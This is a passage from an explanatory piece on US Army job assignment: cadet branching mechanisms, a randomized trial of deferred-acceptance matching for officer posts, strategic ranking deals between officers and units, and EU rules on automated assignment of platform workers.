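Soldiers, like the refugees in the Swiss trial, have little power to turn a placement down. An officer who graduates from the US Military Academy at West Point owes the Army at least five years on active duty, and cadets there can't declare any branch, such as infantry or military intelligence, unacceptable. Pay depends mainly on rank and length of service, so it does little to fill unpopular posts. Where a company could offer more money, the Army mostly has to offer something else, such as a choice of location, or order someone to take the post.

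Officers can leave once they have served the years they owe, so a bad assignment may lead an officer to leave the Army several years later. About 45% of each year's lieutenants have historically stayed long enough to become majors, according to Seck, in *Army to downplay bonuses, ramp up job flexibility in retention efforts*. Major General Hope Rampy, who heads the Army's Human Resources Command, told reporters that a choice of station or training had mattered far more than bonuses in recent recruiting, citing the fact that recruiting rose while bonuses fell. That suggests some of the earlier bonuses were unnecessary, but recruiting could have risen for other reasons.

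### Aptitude tests and quotas

Armed forces usually sort new enlisted recruits with an aptitude test and a quota for each job. American recruits take the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, a set of short tests in subjects such as arithmetic, vocabulary and electronics. The Army combines the scores in different ways for different kinds of work and sets a minimum combined score for each job. Recruits can then choose among the jobs they qualify for that still have training places.

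A minimum score keeps out people who would probably fail the training, but it doesn't ensure the best overall assignment. Suppose one place is left in radar repair and one in vehicle repair, and both require a score of 95. Recruit P scores 120 for radar and 110 for vehicles, while recruit Q scores 100 and 108. If P signs up first and picks vehicles, Q gets radar and their scores add up to 210. The opposite assignment would total 228. Both assignments fill the quotas with qualified people, so the rules treat them as equally good, whereas Thorndike's approach would choose the second.

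Quotas depend on how many people the Army can train. Nieberg (2026), in *The Army doesn’t need volume anymore. Now it’s looking for ‘precise’ recruits*, reports that the Army wants 65,000 recruits in the 2027 fiscal year. It has enough training places overall but is short of them in fields such as cyber, air defence and electronic warfare. A recruit with an excellent score may still not get a job because the course for it is full. Some jobs take 20 weeks to learn and others two or three years. The Army plans to have 2,000 to 3,000 soldiers in a new drone specialty, depending partly on whether it can find enough barracks and instructors.

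### Career managers and the officer market

The Army long relied on career managers to match officers due to move with posts that needed filling. A manager may know that an officer's child needs treatment at a particular hospital, but an officer who hears about only a few openings can't tell what else is available. The Army's officer market, which began in 2019, shows everyone the same vacancies, so there is no "hidden menu of jobs", as one manager told Sherwood.

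These managers still help decide which posts to fill and advise officers on using the market. They may not tell an officer that a unit has ranked them first, or tell the unit how the officer has ranked it. The Army has also tested a two-sided market for full-time soldiers in its Reserve. In the U.S. Army's *IPPS-A Marketplace changing way HRC determines Active Guard Reserve assignments*, staff who work on the system say that soldiers like seeing every open position.

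An officer's choice of posts depends on their specialty. In the 2020 market, infantry had more jobs available than a small field such as foreign area officer, according to Army Times (2020). For most officers, their specialty starts with the branch they receive as cadets.

### Merit order and extra years of service

West Point assigns cadets to one of 17 branches in their final year. Before 2006, the academy went down the Order of Merit List, a ranking by performance, and gave each cadet their favourite among the remaining places. Sönmez (2024) argues in *Minimalist Market Design* that this method suited an organization built on hierarchy and trust, because better performers chose first and nobody could gain by misstating their preferences.

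The Army was losing too many junior officers. Starting with the class of 2006, it let cadets improve their chances at a branch by promising to serve eight years instead of five. Some senior officers objected that cadets low on the merit list could now "buy" a branch ahead of higher-ranked cadets. Supporters replied that willingness to serve longer was a kind of merit. As a compromise, the Army applied the new priority to only a quarter of the places in each branch.

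Each cadet ranked the branches and marked those for which they would serve three extra years. Merit alone decided the first 75% of a branch's places. For the last 25%, volunteers went ahead of everyone else and were ranked among themselves by merit. A volunteer who got one of these last places owed the extra three years.

Tobias Switzer identified problems with this method in a 2011 thesis. Suppose a branch has eight places, so merit decides six of them, and exactly eight cadets want to join. Cadet 7 on the merit list volunteers for the extra years and cadet 8 does not. Both get in, but cadet 7 owes eight years and cadet 8 owes five, even though cadet 7 has the better record and would have got in without volunteering. Volunteering was still a sensible precaution, because if cadet 7 had not volunteered and two lower-ranked cadets had, those two would have taken the last places.

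Cadets also couldn't say on the form whether they would rather serve longer in one branch or go to another. Suppose cadet 7's first choice is infantry for five years, followed by military intelligence for five years and then infantry for eight. If cadet 7 volunteers to serve eight years in infantry, the software will try the eight-year infantry place before military intelligence. If cadet 7 doesn't volunteer, the software may give the infantry place to someone else, even when cadet 7 would have served eight years rather than go to a third branch. Sönmez notes that cadets could even get a worse place by moving up the merit list. A small rise might move this cadet from a five-year place in military intelligence to an eight-year infantry place that they like less.

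In *Matching With (Branch‐of‐Choice) Contracts at the United States Military Academy*, Sönmez and Switzer (2013) proposed asking cadets to rank combinations of branch and length of service, so that "infantry for five years" and "infantry for eight years" would be separate entries on the list. A version of deferred acceptance would then use these rankings to assign each cadet a branch and a length of service.

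In the branch with eight places, cadets 7 and 8 would both apply for five years and get in if nobody else wanted to join. If cadet 9 applies for five years, fails, and then offers eight, cadet 9 takes cadet 8's place. Cadet 8 can then offer eight years and take cadet 7's place, and cadet 7 can offer eight years and take cadet 9's. Cadets 7 and 8 end up with the last two places and owe eight years each, while cadet 9 goes to another branch. Competition from cadet 9 gains the Army six years of service without changing who gets in.

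The proof that this works relies on recent theory. Earlier results assumed that a branch that accepts an offer when it has many to choose from would also accept it when it has fewer. The Army's rules break this assumption. Suppose a branch has both a five-year and an eight-year offer from one cadet. If many stronger cadets apply, the branch accepts the eight-year offer for one of its last places. If few do, the cadet qualifies on merit and the branch accepts the five-year offer instead. The economists John Hatfield and Fuhito Kojima had shown that the assumption needs to hold only for cadets with a single offer on file, and the Army's rules meet this weaker condition.

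The Army declined the reform for years. It could cancel extra years of service that a cadet had promised unnecessarily, and it couldn't detect the other problem because its form didn't collect information about it. Sönmez reports that such anomalies affected only about 2% of cadets on average. Switzer's first proposal had been even less attractive, because it gave volunteers priority for every place in a branch, which abandoned the compromise with the senior officers.

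### The dead zone

The Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains officers at civilian universities, had a worse problem. Its cadets could list only three branches. ROTC filled the first 50% of places in each branch by merit, and the next 15% went in merit order to cadets who promised extra years of service. The last 35% went to cadets in the lower half of the merit list who made the same promise. ROTC wanted to keep its weakest cadets from being concentrated in the least popular branches.

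In a branch with 20 places, 13 were open to strong cadets and seven were reserved for the lower half. If cadets in the top fifth of the list took all 13, someone 30% of the way down had no chance, but someone 55% of the way down might still get in. The Army called the part of the list that was shut out the "dead zone". In aviation, typically the most competitive branch, it ran from about 20% to 50% of the way down. About half of the branches could have a dead zone.

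Cadets discussed the problem on an internet forum, including the temptation to lower their own ranking on purpose. One described having to either "do your best and kiss your branch choice goodbye" or do badly and get the branch you wanted. The posts don't show how many cadets deliberately lowered their ranking, but the rule gave them a clear reason to.

Sönmez suggested dropping the reserved places and letting cadets offer several lengths of extra service. A weaker cadet who badly wanted aviation could then outbid a stronger one. This would remove the reward for doing badly, but it would spread ability across branches only if enough weaker cadets promised more years than stronger ones. Sönmez accepted that only evidence could show whether they would.

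### The redesign of cadet branching

West Point's method finally failed because of a different reform. In 2012, the Army began experimenting with talent-based branching, in which each branch rates cadets high, medium or low. For the class of 2020, it made these ratings part of the match. Each branch ranked cadets by rating, then by merit. Promising extra years of service moved a cadet ahead only of others with the same rating, but it now did so for every place in the branch. The Army still required the extra years for at most a quarter of the places, starting with the lowest-ranked volunteers.

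If a branch fills eight places and five of the successful cadets volunteered to serve extra years, only the two lowest-ranked volunteers owe them. The other three may have jumped ahead of classmates with better records without owing any extra service. The Army can't correct this by cancelling years, because those classmates are now in other branches. Whether a cadet should volunteer depended on how many lower-ranked cadets would do the same. West Point held a rehearsal in 2019, showed cadets the results and gave them six days to change their lists. An official involved welcomed the openness but didn't know "what 21-year-olds will do with that information".

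The Army then sought the economists' help, and Lieutenant Colonel Kyle Greenberg led the redesign at West Point, working with Parag Pathak and Sönmez. The Army wanted a method that respected merit, retained officers longer, placed them where their talents fit and kept the cadets' trust. West Point began using a version of Sönmez and Switzer's procedure in autumn 2020, and the Army extended it to ROTC the same year.

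The Army still had to decide how to weigh extra years of service against a better rating. Suppose two cadets want one of the last places in a branch. Cadet J has a high rating and offers five years, while cadet K has a medium rating and offers eight. K gets the place if extra years outrank everything, but J gets it if they count only among cadets with the same rating. The first rule brings in more years of service, and the second puts more weight on talent. The procedure works with either rule. Sönmez points out in *Cadet-Branch Matching* that because cadets can report their preferences honestly, the Army can also accurately estimate how many years of service a different rule would produce.

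In 2024, Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez published a proof that no other procedure has all four of the following properties:

- no cadet gets an assignment they consider worse than having none;
- no branch leaves a place empty if a cadet would prefer it, at the normal length of service, to the place they got;
- no cadet has justified envy;
- no cadet can gain by misstating their preferences.

Justified envy has a wider meaning here because a cadet can object to someone else's place by offering to serve on different terms. Suppose a branch gives its last place to cadet L for five years of service, when it could still have given one more of its places to someone serving eight. Cadet M is lower on the merit list than L but would have served eight years. M has no claim to the place for five years but may have one for eight, depending on how much weight the Army gives to extra service.

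The clearest gain for cadets is that they can list what they want without guessing what others will do, and they owe extra years of service only if they needed to offer them to get their branch. Assignments probably improved only slightly over the 2006 method, since its anomalies affected so few people. They improved more over the 2020 method, whose failures were more frequent and more serious. The proof takes the branches' ratings as given, so it can't show whether those ratings identify the people who will become good officers.

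Lincoln (2025) reports in *Talent-Based Branching* that the round that ended in December 2025 placed more than 3,800 new officers from West Point and ROTC, and that almost 90% matched with their "top branch preferences". Lincoln doesn't say how many choices count as top, so the figure may be much higher than the share who got their first choice.

Cadets also take tests that produce a personal "best fit" list of branches, which they can use to revise their rankings. If a cadet then moves an unpopular branch to the top and gets it, the match counts as a success, whether the advice was good or the cadet gave up on what they wanted. The Army also merged transportation, ordnance and quartermaster into one logistics branch for new officers that year. The merger alone could raise the figure, because a cadet who wanted transportation but would once have gone to ordnance now gets logistics either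 way.

Some officers get a second chance at a branch or post. Seck describes a pilot that offered up to 300 lieutenants a transfer out of infantry, armour, field artillery or engineering, which had too many officers, into fields that had too few, such as finance and signals. The transfers are voluntary but go only in that direction, so they don't help a finance officer who would rather be in the infantry. Another pilot let 35 lieutenants stay at one of five divisions for their next assignment after the course for new captains. Sherwood (2026) reports in *2025 CGRIP a Success, Army Expands Program for 2026* that the Army is expanding this second pilot, but 35 officers are too few to show much about whether such offers keep people in the service.

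### Counting only junior captains' preferences

In 2025, the Army piloted a match that did not use units' rankings of officers. It limited the pilot to junior captains because, as Sherwood explains, they develop their skills in their first command or staff job. A unit therefore gains less from choosing among them than among senior officers, whose abilities differ more. For higher ranks, the Army planned to keep using both officers' and units' rankings. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Sernett, who oversaw the distribution of officers, said the Army could also restore units' rankings for captains if the pilot went badly.

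Sherwood doesn't describe how the software chooses between captains who want the same post, but the method affects whether they can safely rank posts honestly. Suppose captains S and T both want post X most, and the only other post left is Y. S lists Y second and T lists it tenth. If the software minimizes the sum of the list positions captains receive, it will give X to T, because S loses less by taking Y. T could get this advantage dishonestly by moving Y down the list, below eight posts that other captains are sure to take. Letting captains choose in random order would remove the temptation, but bad luck would leave some of them with posts far down their lists.

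### Choosing commanders

The Army selects battalion and brigade commanders separately. In 2019, it began testing the Command Assessment Program, which examined nearly 2,000 candidates a year. Candidates took psychological tests of traits such as reasoning ability and self-awareness, and received scores for writing, speaking and physical fitness. Peers and subordinates also assessed them anonymously. In January 2025, the Army announced that the programme would be permanent (U.S. Army, *Army publishes directive establishing the Command Assessment Program*, 2025). It cancelled the programme later that year and went back to selection boards, in which senior officers rank candidates using evaluations written by the candidates' superiors.

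Task & Purpose's *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders* describes how little time and information these boards have. In 2019, the Army's chief of staff said they reviewed more than 1,000 files, some for only minutes. A former officer who took part in three rounds of the assessment programme calculated that the most important comment in an evaluation averaged 18 words. A board usually looks at five evaluations per officer, so these comments total about 90 words.

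One candidate came last of 30 on a board's list and first in the assessment. The two methods clearly measured different things, but only the candidate's later record in command could show which ranking was right. The former officer said anonymous reviews often exposed bullies, and that it was easy to tell one person with a grudge from several people describing the same extreme behaviour. It may be harder to tell a bad leader from a demanding one whom many subordinates dislike.

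A single ranking also doesn't show which command suits which officer. Everett Spain, a colonel who taught leadership at West Point, gave the example of sending the best company commander to advise a foreign army. Leading soldiers much like oneself is different from influencing people from another culture, so an officer placed lower in the ranking who enjoys working abroad might do better.

A record 54% of officers opted out of the programme in 2024, compared with an average of 40% in 2019, according to Fletcher's *Army Cancels Command Assessment Program After 5 Years*. Fletcher takes this as a sign that the programme had not made command more attractive. But if many of the officers who opted out expected bad reviews from their subordinates, the programme was working as intended. The Army gave little explanation for ending it, saying only that the decision was in line with a Pentagon memo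 ordering a review of how the services evaluate and promote officers.

### What AI does in Army assignment now

In August 2026, the software company Salesforce said that the Defense Department and the Army's Human Resources Command had approved its AI agents for work with sensitive information. The approval covers the most sensitive unclassified work (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks*). The Human Resources Command also runs officers' assignments, but approval to handle personnel data does not show that the agents choose who goes where. The announcement also came from the company selling the product.

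The Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, is already in use but so far only answers questions. *Army exceeds recruiting projections, revamps approach, harnesses AI* (Lacdan, 2026) reports that it has about 12,000 users. Johnny Davis, the general in charge of recruiting, said it would eventually carry out tasks as well.

In December 2026, *US Army revamps recruiting to focus on 'precision' screening for high-need jobs* (Seck, 2026) reported another change in Army recruiting. Davis used "precision" to mean looking for people to fill particular jobs, whereas recruiters had previously tried to fill basic training with anyone who qualified. Nieberg's account of his remarks doesn't mention AI, though the term may suggest automated selection. The change affects assignment because it gives the Army's shortages more weight in deciding which jobs recruiters promote.

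The table separates the tools that affect assignments from those that so far only provide information or have permission to operate.

| Tool | What it does | Status | Effect on assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadet branching software | Matches cadets to branches | In use | Produces the match |
| Cadets' "best fit" list | Suggests branches from test results | In use | Recommends; cadets write their own rankings |
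| Skills-matching tool for officers | Compares an officer's skills with a post's requirements | Planned in 2024 | Would recommend |
| Staff Sgt. Star | Answers recruits' questions | In use; further tasks planned | None reported |
| Salesforce agents | Administrative tasks | Approved, according to the company | None reported |

The matching procedure is therefore the software with the most influence over officers' careers, and it follows fixed rules that a cadet can check by hand in a small example. AI agents could gain influence without formal power to decide. For example, an agent might summarize files for a selection board that has only minutes to read each one. The officers would still vote, but they might pass over a candidate for command because the summary left out a sentence.

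## The US Army's randomized trial of algorithmic assignment

When the Army first tried a matching algorithm on officers' posts, in autumn 2019, it randomly chose which officers the algorithm would match and which ones career managers would match by hand. Davis and colleagues proposed the trial and published the results in Econometrica in March 2026. The trial was the first randomized test of the algorithm, deferred acceptance, in a large labour market. The Army did the matching itself and had the final say on every assignment.

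The trial took place within the Army Talent Alignment Process, the market in which officers and units rank each other. Officers compete only with others of the same rank and occupation, so infantry captains and logistics majors have separate markets. Davis and colleagues randomly assigned 115 of these markets, with a total of 9,577 officers, either to the algorithm or to career managers. They randomized whole markets because the algorithm matches everyone in a market together. The Army left out about 4,000 specialists, such as lawyers and chaplains.

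Officers and units could talk to each other and change their rankings until the market closed. Neither side could see the other's full list, but on the website a unit could see whether an officer had ranked one of its jobs in the top 10% of the market, and an officer could see whether a unit had ranked them for a job.

### Before and after the algorithm

In both groups, the Army began by removing vacancies until there were as many jobs as officers. Career managers then placed officers with special circumstances, such as a spouse in the Army or unusual family needs. These officers typically made up about 10% of a market.

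In the comparison markets, most managers turned next to mutual first choices, where an officer and a unit had ranked each other first. The Army had told them to honour these if they could. They matched everyone else as they thought best.

In the other markets, the software made the remaining assignments after the special cases. It needed complete lists, but many officers and units had ranked only some of their options. The Army added the missing entries at the bottom of each list, either at random or according to its own priorities. An officer who ranked five jobs and got none of them was therefore considered for the others in an order set by chance or by the Army. The software then ran the officer-proposing version of deferred acceptance, which is strategy-proof for officers.

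Managers reviewed the results and changed the assignments of 5% to 10% of officers. One reason was that the software had incomplete data on qualifications. *User feedback to improve assignment system before next cycle* (Suits, 2020) reports that the software gave some officers jobs they weren't qualified for, and that staff corrected these assignments by hand. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Commanders Guide to Talent Alignment 2019* (2019), the Army may also change an assignment that both the officer and the unit want. The researchers expected such limits to affect only a small share of matches, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry.

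The table shows roughly how officers in each group got their jobs.

| How the match came about | Manager markets | Algorithm markets |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual first choice | 46% | 45% |
| Algorithm, without a mutual first choice | 1% | 28% |
| Career manager, including special cases | 53% | 27% |

Deferred acceptance always matches an officer and a unit that rank each other first, and managers usually did the same. The two methods could therefore differ only for the remaining officers. Managers placed about half of those officers even in the markets assigned to the algorithm, partly because the Army didn't use it in about one in eleven of those markets.

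### What changed and what did not

| Outcome | Manager markets | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Officers with justified envy | 9.6% | −3.2 points |
| Average position of the job on the officer's list | 7.9 | 1.3 places better |
| Average position of the officer on the unit's list | 2.7 | 0.4 places better |
| Match changes by managers, per officer | 1.38 | −0.49 (35% fewer) |
| Days from market close to final match | 25 | −3.4 |
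| Left the Army by September 2021 | 6.6% | −1.1 points |
| Left the Army by September 2022 | 15.1% | −0.3 points (not significant) |
| Top ratings in first-year evaluations | 48.3% | −0.6 points (not significant) |
| Promoted by September 2022 | 29.6% | +0.5 points (not significant) |

Justified envy would have disappeared if the algorithm had made every match, but some remained because managers overrode it. A single override can give several people justified envy. Suppose a manager moves an officer into a job that three other officers preferred to their own. If the unit ranked those three above the officer who got the job, all three have justified envy.

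In both groups of markets, units were less likely to rank Black officers than white officers with similar performance records and backgrounds. If prejudice explains any of that gap, the algorithm's assignments will reflect it. Suits reports that the Army checked how the 2019 market distributed officers by performance, diversity and gender, and found that the distribution was similar to past years. The market apparently did not make the distribution less fair, but the distribution in past years may also have been unfair.

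Officers assigned by the algorithm got jobs they had ranked higher, but the difference is not statistically significant under a stricter test designed for trials with few groups. They also reported no clear increase in satisfaction with their assignments or with the market. NBER's summary of the project, *An Experimental Evaluation of a Matching Market Mechanism*, says that the algorithm "significantly improved satisfaction", which is true only if getting a higher-ranked job counts as satisfaction.

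The algorithm saved managers work, but part of the 35% drop comes from how the researchers counted changes. If a manager matched an officer by hand without a mutual first choice, that counted as at least one change, while a match by the algorithm counted as none. Letting the software make those matches accounts for perhaps half of the drop. The earlier finish doesn't depend on this definition, and it gave officers three more days to plan their moves.

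The algorithm reduced departures by about a sixth in the first year, but by the end of the second year the two groups had almost equal departure rates. The algorithm may have delayed some departures without preventing them. The second-year estimate is compatible with anything from 0.9 percentage points more departures to 1.5 percentage points fewer. The first-year result is also uncertain because Davis and colleagues measured retention on three dates. After a strict correction for this, a result at least as strong would appear by chance about 15% of the time.

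The trial rules out large effects on evaluations of officers, but these evaluations mostly show how an officer compares with colleagues, because senior officers can give the top rating to no more than 49% of the people they evaluate. If better matches had improved everyone's work in a unit, the cap would have kept the share with top ratings from rising much.

### Why new managers benefited most

Just over half of the career managers were in their first year in the role and had never run the main annual market. Under these managers, the algorithm raised first-year retention by 1.9 points and promotions by 2.9 points, and matches were final 6.5 days sooner. Under experienced managers, it improved none of these, and slightly fewer officers were still in the Army in September 2020.

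Davis and colleagues argue that the algorithm's benefit depends on what it replaces. A new manager faced with 80 officers and 80 jobs can easily miss good combinations that someone with a year's practice would find. The promotion results fit this explanation. Among officers matched by hand, those with experienced managers were 2.8 points more likely to be promoted, almost exactly the gain the algorithm produced under new managers. The algorithm also gave officers under new managers jobs about two places higher on their lists, but made no clear difference under experienced ones.

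The retention results fit this explanation less well, because officers matched by hand were no more likely to stay if their manager was experienced. The Army also didn't assign managers to markets at random, so experienced managers may have handled different kinds of markets than inexperienced ones.

The pattern becomes erratic when the researchers divide the markets further, by how many officers the units tended to rank. In markets where units ranked few officers, the algorithm raised promotions by 5.4 points under new managers and lowered them by 10.7 points under experienced ones. It is hard to see why the algorithm would do that much harm under experienced managers, and with 115 markets split four ways, chance may explain much of the pattern. The evidence that the algorithm helped new managers is therefore suggestive, and it is stronger for the time saved than for officers' careers.

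### Agreeing to rank each other first

Davis and colleagues suspected that many of the officers and units that ranked each other first had agreed to do so in advance, and they found a way to test this. Without such agreements, the large share of mutual first choices would be good news, because it would mean that officers and units liked each other.

Many units advertise several jobs with the same description at the same base and have to rank officers separately for each. Suppose a unit has four such jobs and ranks an officer first for job 3 only. If the officer wants to join the unit but has had no contact with it, they have no reason to prefer any of the four jobs, so there is only a one-in-four chance that they will rank job 3 first.

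The researchers looked at officers whose first choice was one of a set of identical jobs, at least one of which had ranked them first. They simulated random choices among the identical jobs 10,000 times. Officers actually picked a job that had ranked them first just over 90% of the time, more than double the rate expected from random choice and 44 percentage points above the highest simulated result. This happened in both groups of markets.

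Officers clearly knew which listing to choose, but some may have learned it from the website's hint that a unit had ranked them for a particular job. They could also have chosen the right listing while ranking honestly, since an officer who truly likes a unit best has good reason to find out which of its jobs to put first.

The evidence that officers misstated their preferences comes from surveys. While the market was open, 84% of officers in the manager markets said they would keep their first choice even if the Army could guarantee them any job. The algorithm raised that share by only 1.2 percentage points, although it should have made it safe for officers to rank jobs honestly. Only 24% said their lists always reflected their true preferences, and the algorithm raised that share by 2.4 points. Only about half of the officers answered a later survey, given when they learned their assignments.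 In that survey, 69% said they had put their true favourite first, with no clear difference between the groups.

Officers can benefit from misstating their preferences even under a strategy-proof procedure, because the theorem assumes that a unit's ranking doesn't depend on what officers tell it. Davis and colleagues show this with a small model, though the numbers below are not theirs. Three officers all value job A at 10, job B at 7 and job C at 1. The units offering A and C rank the officers at random, but the unit offering B favours anyone who ranks it first.

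If all three officers rank the jobs honestly, each has an equal chance of every job, worth 6 on average. If one of them ranks B first, that officer is certain to get B, which is worth 7. The other two are left with A and C, worth 5.5 on average, so they have a reason to rank B first as well. Once all three do so, every list is false and each officer's average is back to 6, but an officer who went back to an honest list while the others did not would drop to 5.5.

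In *aim marketplace*, jschless, an officer who took part in the market, describes this pressure. The officer's second-choice unit said the officer was its top pick and wanted a commitment. Saying no risked losing the job to someone else. The officer also came across a unit that had offered the same job to two people. In jschless's simulations, participants who followed the rules did worse than those who made deals, but if everyone made deals, the results were about the same as if nobody did. The preferences in the simulations were invented, so the results illustrate the incentive but don't measure it.

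### Coordination after the trial

The Army adopted the algorithm in all its officer markets the following year. Kyle Greenberg, one of the trial's three researchers, co-wrote a 2020 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that advised officers to rank jobs honestly. Before the October 2021 market, the Army required officers and units to agree not to ask each other about their preferences. The agreement was modelled on the hospital match's code of conduct.

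Mutual first choices became more common anyway. The table gives officers' own accounts, for the same ranks and occupations as the trial's algorithm markets.

| Market | Changed their list to get a mutual first choice | Top-ranked job was not their true favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | not asked | 31% |
| 2020 | 66% | 46% |
| 2021 | 58% | 38% |

The Army changed the wording of the questions between surveys, and the response rate varied from about half to three-quarters, so the exact trend is uncertain. The agreement may have helped a little, since both figures were lower in 2021 than in 2020. Some of the false first choices probably did officers little harm. Of the 38% in 2021, more than half had put one of their true top three first, but 5% of all respondents had put first a job outside their true top ten.

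The Army sends officers mixed messages. Career managers may not reveal anyone's rankings, but one told Sherwood in 2024 that they try to get every officer a "one-for-one match", the Army's term for a mutual first choice, because it means both sides are satisfied. An officer could reasonably conclude that the Army wants officers to arrange such matches.

Greenberg and his colleagues proposed giving each officer a limited number of "market coins" to send to units as a sign of interest, separately from the ranking. In 2019, officers could move jobs in and out of their top 10% as often as they liked, so units didn't know whom to believe. The limit on coins would make the signal more credible, but a commander could still ask an officer for a promise. The later pilot for junior captains ignores units' rankings, so a unit has nothing to offer in return for a promise.

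### Why first-choice rates mislead

The Army presented the 2019 market as a success largely because so many officers got their first choice. The Army Times headline *almost half of officers match to their top job choice under new system* (2019) referred to a preliminary count of mutual first choices, where the officer and the unit ranked each other first. *More than half of officers receive top choice in first ATAP cycle* (Kimmons, 2020) reports that in the final count, more than 55% of officers got their first choice and 47% got a mutual first choice. About 85% of the first-choice matches were therefore mutual, and officers and units can arrange mutual matches between themselves.

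Major General J.P. McGee, who led the Army's talent management task force, told reporters in February 2020 that "first choice" meant a one-to-one match with a unit, not necessarily the job at the top of an officer's "dream list".

In the model with jobs A, B and C, suppose each officer makes a deal with a different unit and ranks it first. All three get the job they ranked first, but only one gets the job they all wanted most. The 100% first-choice rate would reflect the deals, and the officers would be no happier than if the Army had drawn lots.

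Officers' lists suggest that something like this happened. The lists were more alike in the previous year's market, when few units ranked officers. The average correlation between two officers' rankings was 0.17 that year and 0.06 to 0.09 in the trial. When fewer officers list the same jobs first, more of them can get their first choice. Officers may have ranked units higher because those units showed interest in them, although they may also have learned from interviews which jobs suited them.

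In the trial, mutual first choices accounted for 45% of matches in the algorithm's markets and 46% in the managers' markets, even though the algorithm reduced justified envy by a third. The share of mutual first choices is therefore not a reliable way to judge which method is better.

The Army continued to publish similar figures. The Army Talent Management Task Force's *Army TMTF Talent Management Annual Report 2021 Part2* (2021) reports that 69% of officers got one of their top three choices and 83% got one of their top ten. In the 2019 market, the top-three figure was about 67%. A false first choice affects these wider measures less, but they still compare the assignment with the list an officer submitted. The Army could instead ask officers anonymously, after some months in a post, how it compares with the jobs they truly wanted.

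### Jobs that change after the ranking

Even an honest ranking is of little use if the job changes. Prueitt attributes many of these changes to the Army's reorganization. As the Army cuts older formations and builds new units, such as those that defend against drones, posts can disappear or change while the market is open or after it closes. Officers may then blame the unit for a decision it didn't make. Prueitt also reports complaints about rushed or insincere interviews.

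Prueitt also describes officers who research a unit at length and get no reply to their questions. Some units leave the answers to whoever is about to leave the job, without guidance from the commander. He advises units to contact officers early, because those that did so ranked higher on officers' lists. Early contact is sensible recruiting, but it also gives both sides more time to make a deal.

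Deferred acceptance can't fix these problems, because it uses the lists as they stand when the market closes. The Army could tell officers about a major change and let them rank again before it runs the algorithm. For changes after the match, the Army could at least record how many officers got a substantially different job from the one they ranked.

### Would it work for other employers?

Army officers are more like civilian managers than one might expect. Only about a quarter of the officers in the trial worked in combat occupations such as infantry and armour. The largest groups were in logistics, intelligence and communications, and Davis and colleagues found little sign that the effects differed between combat and other officers. Any large organization that regularly moves many people at once would probably save administrative time too, especially if the staff who match people to jobs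 are often new.

The benefits for workers are harder to predict. The Army's managers could already see both sides' rankings and tried to honour mutual first choices, so the trial measured only the effect of using an algorithm. A company whose managers assign people without asking them would make a much bigger change by adopting the whole system, because it would also start collecting preferences. The trial may therefore understate what such a company would gain.

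Deals are likely to be at least as common in a smaller firm, where employees often know the managers who might hire them. Lying to a future boss is also risky there, so managers may readily believe an employee's promise to rank their team first. Deferred acceptance should have more effect where employees and managers have little contact, or where applicants are ranked by something they can't negotiate, such as exam results or a lottery. In the Army's markets, the algorithm raised second-year retention by 1.8 percentage points where units tended to rank fewer officers, but not where they ranked more.

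Pay and the freedom to quit could also change the results in a company. A civilian manager, unlike an Army unit, can often offer a raise to get a particular person, and an employee who dislikes a new post can usually resign within weeks. A bad match might therefore harm a company more than it harms the Army, but the company would also have other ways to prevent it.

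## Legal rights against automated assignment

Workers who can't bargain with an operator, or can't afford to quit, may still have legal rights against automated assignment. The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts important decisions that software makes alone. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, usually called the Platform Work Directive, adds rights for people who get work through apps. The AI Act will add duties for companies that make or use some kinds of assignment software.

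Most of these rights let a worker challenge a single decision, such as a suspension, but far fewer cover what the system is designed to optimize. For example, if a platform's software gives no weight to drivers' standby time, explaining to one driver why another got a trip won't reduce the time drivers spend waiting.

### Who the Platform Work Directive covers

The directive applies to companies that provide a service at a customer's request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to organize the paid work of individuals. It covers Uber and Glovo, but not a supermarket's rota software, a hospital match or an army's posting system.

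Some of the rights belong to everyone who works through a platform, and others only to employees. Article 5 makes it easier to qualify as an employee. Where the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes employment unless the platform proves otherwise. Not every driver will qualify, however. In January 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to give all Uber drivers in the Netherlands the employee status that the union FNV wanted for them, according to Eurofound (2026). Many drivers will therefore have only the rights that also cover the self-employed.

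| Article | Main requirement | Covers the self-employed? | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | No use of certain personal data | Yes | The inputs |
| 8 | Assessment of data-protection risks, after asking workers for their views | Yes | The inputs and safeguards |
| 9 | Disclosure of how the software decides | Yes | Nothing directly, but it exposes priorities |
| 10 | Human oversight, with an evaluation every two years | Yes | The system, if it discriminates or infringes rights |
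| 11 | Explanation and review | Yes, except "business users" | Single decisions, and the system after an infringement |
| 12 | Protection of health and safety | No | The objective, where it endangers workers |
| 13–14 | Consultation or notice before major changes | No | The objective, but only by persuasion |

The business users in the table are self-employed people who offer services to consumers through an online marketplace. A separate 2019 EU regulation governs how marketplaces handle their complaints.

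### Banned data and compulsory disclosure

Under Article 7, platforms may not use automated systems to process data on workers' emotions or private conversations. They may not predict whether someone will join a union or strike, or infer a worker's ethnicity, health or religion. They also may not collect data on people who are neither working nor offering to work, so a platform can record a driver's standby time but has to stop tracking a driver who logs off.

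The ban covers searching a database of faces to identify someone. In the directive's preamble, the European Union explains that a platform may still compare a worker's face with the worker's stored photo, as in a selfie check, if data protection law allows it.

The list in Article 7 doesn't include location, past earnings or refused trips. Under that article, a platform could therefore still use a driver's history to estimate the lowest fare that driver would accept, which is the practice Dubal fears most. Other laws might forbid this.

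Article 9 of the directive requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their automated decisions and the relative importance of each, including how a worker's own behaviour affects the result. Workers must get this information by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. Uber's transparency report lists the factors in its matching but not their weights, so the directive requires more than Uber now publishes.

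A platform can easily state the relative importance of each factor if it assigns work using a handwritten formula, but this is hard with a model like DiDi's GenMatch, which has no such formula. DiDi found that the best weights can differ widely between cities, so even with a formula, one statement for a whole country could mislead.

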